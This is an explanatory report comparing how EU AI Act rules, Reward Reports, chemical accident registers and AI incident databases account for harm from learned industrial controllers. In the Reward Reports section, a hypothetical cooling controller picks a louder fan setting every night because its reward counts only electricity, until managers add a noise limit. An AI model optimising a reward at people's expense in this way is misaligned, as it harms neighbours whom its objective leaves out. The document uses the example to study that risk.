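Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it, under Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act. The employer doesn't have to ask what they think or tell them what the system optimises. This gives a picker less than OSHA's rule gives a chemical worker, who has the right to read the hazard analysis and comment on it.

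The AI Act allows national law to go further. Employee-elected works councils in Germany have a right of co-determination over technology that monitors staff and over many workplace rules on health protection. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A German council could therefore bargain for a limit on picks and have a real chance of getting one.

These duties have not taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply to the listed uses, including infrastructure and employment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Articles 26(7) and 27 apply from the December 2027 date, so until then an employer can install a high-risk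 system without giving the notice the Act requires.

Neighbours in the EU have stronger rights under older laws. The Seveso III directive, on sites that hold dangerous substances, lets the public comment on plans for new sites and on some major changes to existing ones. EU law on industrial emissions lets the public comment on permits. A new controller that keeps a plant within its permit would rarely trigger either consultation, even if it ran the plant closer to the permit's limits and used up a margin that had benefited the neighbours.

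### The harms that Article 9 covers

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

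This duty covers harm from both normal use and foreseeable misuse, so it is broader than the definition that decides whether a controller is high-risk. If a cooling controller did count as a safety component, its provider would have to consider whether louder fans could damage the health of people trying to sleep nearby. But a controller whose only harm is noise would not be classified as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to it.

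Article 9 covers both workers and neighbours, because it doesn't distinguish between them. It doesn't list damage to equipment, though the owner already has reason to worry about that. It covers the environment only indirectly. The Act names environmental protection among its general aims, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes it, so a provider could treat serious pollution as a matter of rights. But a provider could also defensibly read the text as covering only human health, and could then easily leave out harm to an eagle or a slightly warmer climate.

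Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information, and it leaves the provider to judge which risks are foreseeable and acceptable. A software firm in another country may not know that a row of houses stands 80 metres from the fans, and the article doesn't require it to ask.

### Reward Reports

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a way to make such choices visible. They discuss reinforcement learning in social media, transport and energy infrastructure, and organise the risks around four design choices. In a plant, these would be how far ahead the controller counts consequences, what it is rewarded for, which information it receives (including whether there is a microphone at the fence), and how it interacts with other controllers.

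Their remedy is a public document that records what a system optimises and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and several of the same researchers, provides a template. Unlike ordinary documentation of an AI model, a reward report is meant to be updated. A learning system changes the place where it operates, and the people there may react to it, so a description written at launch goes out of date. The designers therefore add an entry whenever they change the objective, recording what prompted the change.

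The template has six parts. Here is how a company might fill them in for the imaginary data centre from the beginning, where setting B uses 15 kWh an hour less than setting A but makes 52 dB of noise at the fence instead of 45:

| Part | Version 1 |
|---|---|
| System details | Cooling controller, started on 1 March; the facility manager answers for it and receives complaints |
| Optimisation intent | Use less electricity. Also watch server temperature and noise at the fence. Known risk: the controller may save power by running the fans harder |
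| Institutional interface | The company's engineers set the limits. Others affected: customers, technicians and 60 households. Residents may request a review |
| Implementation | Reward: minus the electricity used each hour. Hard constraint: 27 °C at the servers. Noise: measured, no limit |
| Evaluation | Four weeks on alternate days against the old rules, comparing electricity, temperature and night-time noise |
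| Maintenance | Review every six months, or after five noise complaints in one month |

In April, six residents complain. The log shows that the controller has chosen B every night because B earns a higher reward. After a meeting, the company adds a hard limit of 50 dB from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which leaves only A during those hours. Version 2 of the report records the new limit, who asked for it and what it costs. Running A instead of B uses an extra 15 kWh an hour, or 120 kWh over the eight hours, which costs $12 a night at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the company had refused, the residents could have pointed out that it was declining to spend 20 cents per household a night.

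The first version would have been useful even before anyone complained. A resident, a journalist or a planning officer could see from the words "measured, no limit" exactly what is missing. A company that had forgotten about noise would probably also notice the omission when it had to list who else the controller affects.

A Reward Report doesn't give those people any power, though. The company decides whom to list, when to hold a review and whether to accept a request. It could also write something vague, such as "we balance efficiency with community needs", and publish no numbers. A report on a chemical plant would face the same security objections as EPA's data tool, and would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

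There is little sign that industry has taken up the idea. The researchers wrote example reports themselves for a DeepMind game-playing program, a film-recommendation system, a traffic-control project and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. No operating company appears to have published one for an industrial controller. Luo and colleagues' paper on BCOOLER contains much of the information needed for the implementation and evaluation sections of such a report, but little for the section on the institutional interface.

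The AI Act will require one similar record. The provider of a high-risk system must state in its technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. The provider must keep this documentation available to the authorities, but doesn't have to show it to workers or neighbours.

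## Which accidents are counted: chemical registers and AI incident databases

If the people who set a plant's limits overlook a group, accident records may later show the harm to that group, but only if somebody has to report it. The United States and the European Union both keep registers of chemical accidents, and their entry rules differ so much that a release can qualify for one and not the other. Nobody is required to report to the public databases of AI incidents, which depend mostly on news coverage.

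### What makes a chemical accident reportable

The US Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate companies. Since March 2020, companies have had to report certain releases to it within eight hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024) limits this duty to unexpected releases into the air from a fixed site that cause a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million of property damage. An injury is serious if a hospital formally admits the person.

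In the EU, national governments notify the European Commission of major accidents at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. An accident qualifies if it meets any one of the thresholds in Annex VI to the Seveso III directive (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012).

| | US Chemical Safety Board | EU, Annex VI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One | One |
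| Injuries on site | One person admitted to hospital | Six people in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Injuries off site | One person admitted to hospital | One person in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Property on site | $1 million, counted together with off-site damage | €2 million |
| Property off site | Counted together with on-site damage | €500,000, or a home that people can no longer use |
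| Evacuation or confinement indoors | No threshold | Over 2 hours, and at least 500 person-hours |
| Loss of drinking water, power, gas or telephone | No threshold | Over 2 hours, and at least 1,000 person-hours |
| Environment | No threshold | For example 10 km of river, 1 hectare of lake or 0.5 hectares of protected habitat |
| Amount of substance involved | No threshold | 5% of the quantity that puts a site in the directive's upper tier |

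The US rule is stricter about injured workers, since it counts an accident if one employee spends a night in hospital. The EU rule gives more weight to people outside the site. It counts an accident that puts either six workers or one neighbour in hospital, and its threshold for damage to neighbours' property is a quarter of the on-site threshold. Similarly, the UK's limit on the yearly risk of death is ten times lower for the public than for workers.

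The US rule defines "general public" but uses the term only to describe who had to evacuate. The rule omits harm to nature, and that omission originated in the law Congress passed to establish the Chemical Safety Board. That law, quoted in the board's *CSB Guidance on Accidental Release Reporting*, refers to releases that may cause death, injury, other serious harm to health or substantial property damage. Harm to fish would probably count only if the fish were someone's property, for instance at a fish farm.

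### A release that injures nobody

Suppose a pipe at a large chemical plant leaks 4 tonnes of ammonia. Police evacuate 400 residents for three hours, and contaminated water from the fire hoses kills the fish along 12 km of river. Nobody is hurt, and the property damage comes to $300,000.

In the United States, the company wouldn't have to tell the board. In the EU, the evacuation amounts to 400 × 3 = 1,200 person-hours, over the threshold of 500, and the serious damage to 12 km of river exceeds the 10 km threshold. Either would be enough for a notification.

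The EU thresholds have gaps too. The accident would have met none of them, including the 10-tonne quantity threshold for ammonia, if the residents had gone home after 1.75 hours and the fish had died along only 4 km. The two-hour condition would also exclude an evacuation of 10,000 people for 1.75 hours, which is 17,500 person-hours.

Suppose that one worker at the American plant breathes in some of the ammonia and spends the night in hospital. The company must then report the release. If it reports directly to the board, it has to say whether there was an evacuation order and, if known, how many people left and whether they were employees or members of the public. The evacuation is recorded only because a worker was hurt, and the form still has no field for the fish. If the company has already reported the release to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, it can send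 the board that report's number instead of the form.

Two real accidents come close to this example. In February 2026, fumes from a rail-car cleaning site in Hockley, Texas, forced a nearby school to evacuate, and a hospital treated and released two students. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, which checks local news against the board's rule, judged the event not reportable and suggested that the board update the rule (*Chemical Incident Reporting*, 2026). In June 2025, an explosion wrecked a furnace at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports an evacuation of 15 employees and $95 million in damage. The damage alone was 95 times the reporting threshold.

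The board can also investigate accidents that put nobody in hospital. In 2023, an explosion at a Dow plant in Louisiana released 31,000 pounds (14 tonnes) of ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. Nobody reported an injury, but the board investigated and made four safety recommendations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). In the EU, the quantity alone would have required a notification, because the threshold for ethylene oxide is 2.5 tonnes.

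### What the registers contain

The Chemical Safety Board had received 586 reports by December 2025, of which 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. That leaves at least 175 reports, about 30%, that involved neither. If every report met one of the three thresholds (death, serious injury or property damage), companies reported those accidents for property damage alone.

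The Chemical Safety Board's public list of accidents doesn't show what share of them harmed people off site. The board publishes each facility's name and location, the date, and whether the accident involved a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, but not whether the people hurt were on or off site. Anyone who wants more detail has to file a freedom-of-information request or wait for one of the board's incident summaries, which cover only some of the accidents. The samples in the board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2025) are brief. The entry for a food plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, lists 22,000 pounds of ammonia, one death, one serious injury, $4 million in damage and the cause, a lift that hit a pipe, but not whether anyone nearby had to leave home.

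The accident histories that companies file with the EPA include evacuations. But Earthjustice's evacuation total for those sites is a number of people, not of accidents, so one accident that sends 10,000 people indoors adds as much to it as 100 accidents that each affect 100 people.

The EU's register, eMARS, has collected more than 1,000 reports since the 1980s, or very roughly 25 a year, compared with about 100 a year for the American board. The entry rules differ too much for this to show that American plants are more dangerous. Suppose 100 accidents in a region each put one worker in hospital for two days, and 10 others each do the same to one neighbour, with no other damage. The EU register would contain only the 10 that harmed neighbours, so all of its entries would involve harm off site, compared with 9% of the 110 entries in the American one.

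Companies also don't always report accidents. The board had expected about 200 reports a year but received 153 between March 2020 and May 2022, 36% of what it expected, according to J. J. Keller's *Agency publicly posts facility submitted data on releases*. That is about 72 a year. From then until December 2025 the rate was about 120 a year, and the board received 46 reports in the last three months of data, close to the pace it had predicted. The increase could be due to more accidents, companies learning about the rule, or the board adding old accidents that companies had reported late. The original estimate may also have been too high.

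A rule that concentrates on deaths and hospital admissions will mostly count harm to workers, because "workers are typically hurt first and worst", as Maya Nye of the environmental health group Coming Clean says in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. A leak at a West Virginia plant in April 2026 killed two workers and injured dozens more people. The same article describes a 2014 spill in the state that contaminated the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of people. Today, a similar spill wouldn't be reportable to the board if none of it reached the air. A spill that left 1,000 people without drinking water for three hours would more than meet the EU's threshold.

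The American register may not last, because the president proposes to give the Chemical Safety Board $0, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. This is the Trump administration's sixth attempt over two terms to close the board, Safety+Health reports in *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says* (2026). The White House argues that the board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the board looks for root causes that the rules may not cover.

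Congress has so far refused to close the Chemical Safety Board. It provided $14 million for the year to 30 September 2026 (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). A House bill would provide $8 million for the following year (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*). A stopgap law extends current federal spending until 11 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*), which should keep the board running at least until then. The board has fewer than 50 employees and was still releasing safety videos in November.

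### How an AI incident gets recorded

The best-known collection of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a published account, usually a news story, of an event in which an AI system seems to have harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event.

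The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that doesn't rely on submissions because its software scans news articles from around the world for those that seem to describe AI incidents. Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the entries easier to analyse, but it can't add events that the database missed.

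These definitions are wider than the chemical rules. They set no minimum number of injuries or kilometres of damaged river, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure. In practice, an event is recorded if a journalist writes about it and mentions AI. Two of the earliest entries concern industrial sites. A robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany crushed a young contractor to death in 2015, and a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, sending 24 workers to hospital. Both events were dramatic enough to become international news, but neither seems to have involved a learned controller searching for better settings.

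There seems to be no published count of entries about AI controllers at industrial sites, and a keyword search wouldn't produce a reliable one. Searching for "robot" would return both of those events, along with delivery robots and toys. Searching for "power plant" would return articles about how much electricity AI uses. MIT's seven risk categories don't help much either, since they include misinformation and system failures but none for industry. A controller that overheated a column would probably be in the same category as a car that misread a road sign. Anyone who makes a count should publish the search terms, the date and the reasons for keeping or dropping each result, since each of these affects the total.

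News stories also tend to leave out details an engineer would want, such as which limits the controller had, who set them, how long it had been running and whether a backup system activated. Harm from normal operation is even less likely to be recorded. The lawsuit over the hum in Mount Pleasant was reported as a story about a data centre's noise. If a learned controller had been setting the fan speeds, the reporters and residents might never have found out.

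The chemical registers have the opposite weakness. A company's report to the American board must include the chemical, the amount released and the number of deaths, but not what was controlling the equipment. Some of the 586 reports could concern plants under AI control without the board knowing.

### The AI Act's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act will add a legal duty to report. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

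- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure. If the company operating the system identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authority.

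The definition covers harm to the environment, which the American chemical rule leaves out. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a provider has to judge whether dead fish along 4 km of river count as serious harm. The word "irreversible" could exclude most infrastructure failures, since engineers eventually restore power after almost any blackout.

The larger gap is that the duty covers only high-risk systems. If an AI controller caused the ammonia leak in the example, its provider would probably have nothing to report under the AI Act, because chemical production isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The national government would notify the Commission under Seveso III, but the notification might not mention AI. Of the systems in the earlier cases, the duty would probably cover only some of the warehouse software.

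Some providers of high-risk systems must already file equivalent reports under another EU law. For the listed uses, Article 73 limits their AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. This spares them from filing twice, but the AI's part in an accident may go unrecorded if the other law's form has no question about it.

The reporting duty can have little effect before the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Even then, the reports will go to authorities, and the Act doesn't require those authorities to publish a register.

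### What a nearly empty record means

Recorded harms from industrial AI controllers are rare, and there are four plausible explanations. Companies may use few such controllers. The controllers may seldom put a plant in danger. Separate safety systems may stop the dangerous situations that do arise. Or the harm may happen without anyone recording it as an AI incident. A simple model shows why the number of entries can't separate these explanations. The expected number of accidents that enter a database each year is

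$$E = N \times d \times q \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of controllers in use, $d$ is how often a year each one brings its plant into a dangerous state, $q$ is the chance that the safety systems then fail, and $p$ is the chance that the resulting accident becomes an entry.

Suppose 500 controllers each cause a dangerous state once in 20 years, safety systems fail 1 time in 100, and each resulting accident has a 40% chance of being entered. The expected number of entries per year is then $E$ = 500 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.1, or one entry every ten years. If the controllers caused dangerous states five times as often but each accident had only an 8% chance of being entered, $E$ would still be 0.1. In both cases, if accidents happen independently, the chance of no entries in five years is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%.

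If $p$ is known, a long period without entries can still rule out a high accident rate. If $p$ were the original 40% and controllers were ten times as dangerous, we would expect an entry every year, and the chance of five years without one would be under 1%. But nobody has measured $p$ for industrial controllers, and $N$ isn't public.

Learned controllers are probably missing from records of explosions and toxic releases largely because they are rarely used. Jang and colleagues describe them as still uncommon at industrial sites, and the published tests cover a handful of plants. Separate safety systems very likely help explain this too, since the butadiene column at Yokkaichi kept its alarms and interlocks. The controllers have a good record, but it is too short to measure the risk of rare accidents. Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of fatal explosions, because a chemical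 register would normally include them, though perhaps without mentioning AI.

Incident databases would not usually record harm from normal operation, such as louder fans at night or nitrous oxide from a sewage tank, so a lack of entries is almost no evidence of safety.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A list of installations with their operating hours would show how widely companies use AI controllers. Determining whether accidents are rare because the controllers are safe or because backup systems intervene would require counts of alarms, manual takeovers and safety shutdowns, with the AI on and off. Shutdowns should stay level or fall with the AI on if the controllers are safe, but become more frequent if the backups are preventing accidents. Many companies could already make this comparison, because the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on safety indicators recommends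 tracking how often safety systems have to act.

The chance of an entry, $p$, is harder to estimate. Researchers could ask a sample of companies, in confidence, for every event in which an AI controller contributed to harm, then look for them in the databases. If 3 of 60 events appeared there, $p$ would be about 5%, or lower if the companies had withheld some. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be less useful because both depend on the news, so neither would include an event that no journalist covered.

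The chemical registers could add one question to their form about whether a learned system was setting or recommending the plant's controls in the 24 hours before the accident. If it was, investigators could ask for its logs and constraint set.

A company can measure harm from normal operation without waiting for reports. It can switch the controller on and off on alternate days, as the engineers did with BCOOLER, and put a microphone at the fence or a nitrous oxide sensor in the tank. A few weeks might be enough for noise, but nitrous oxide would need most of a year because emissions can change as much with the seasons as they did at Avedøre.
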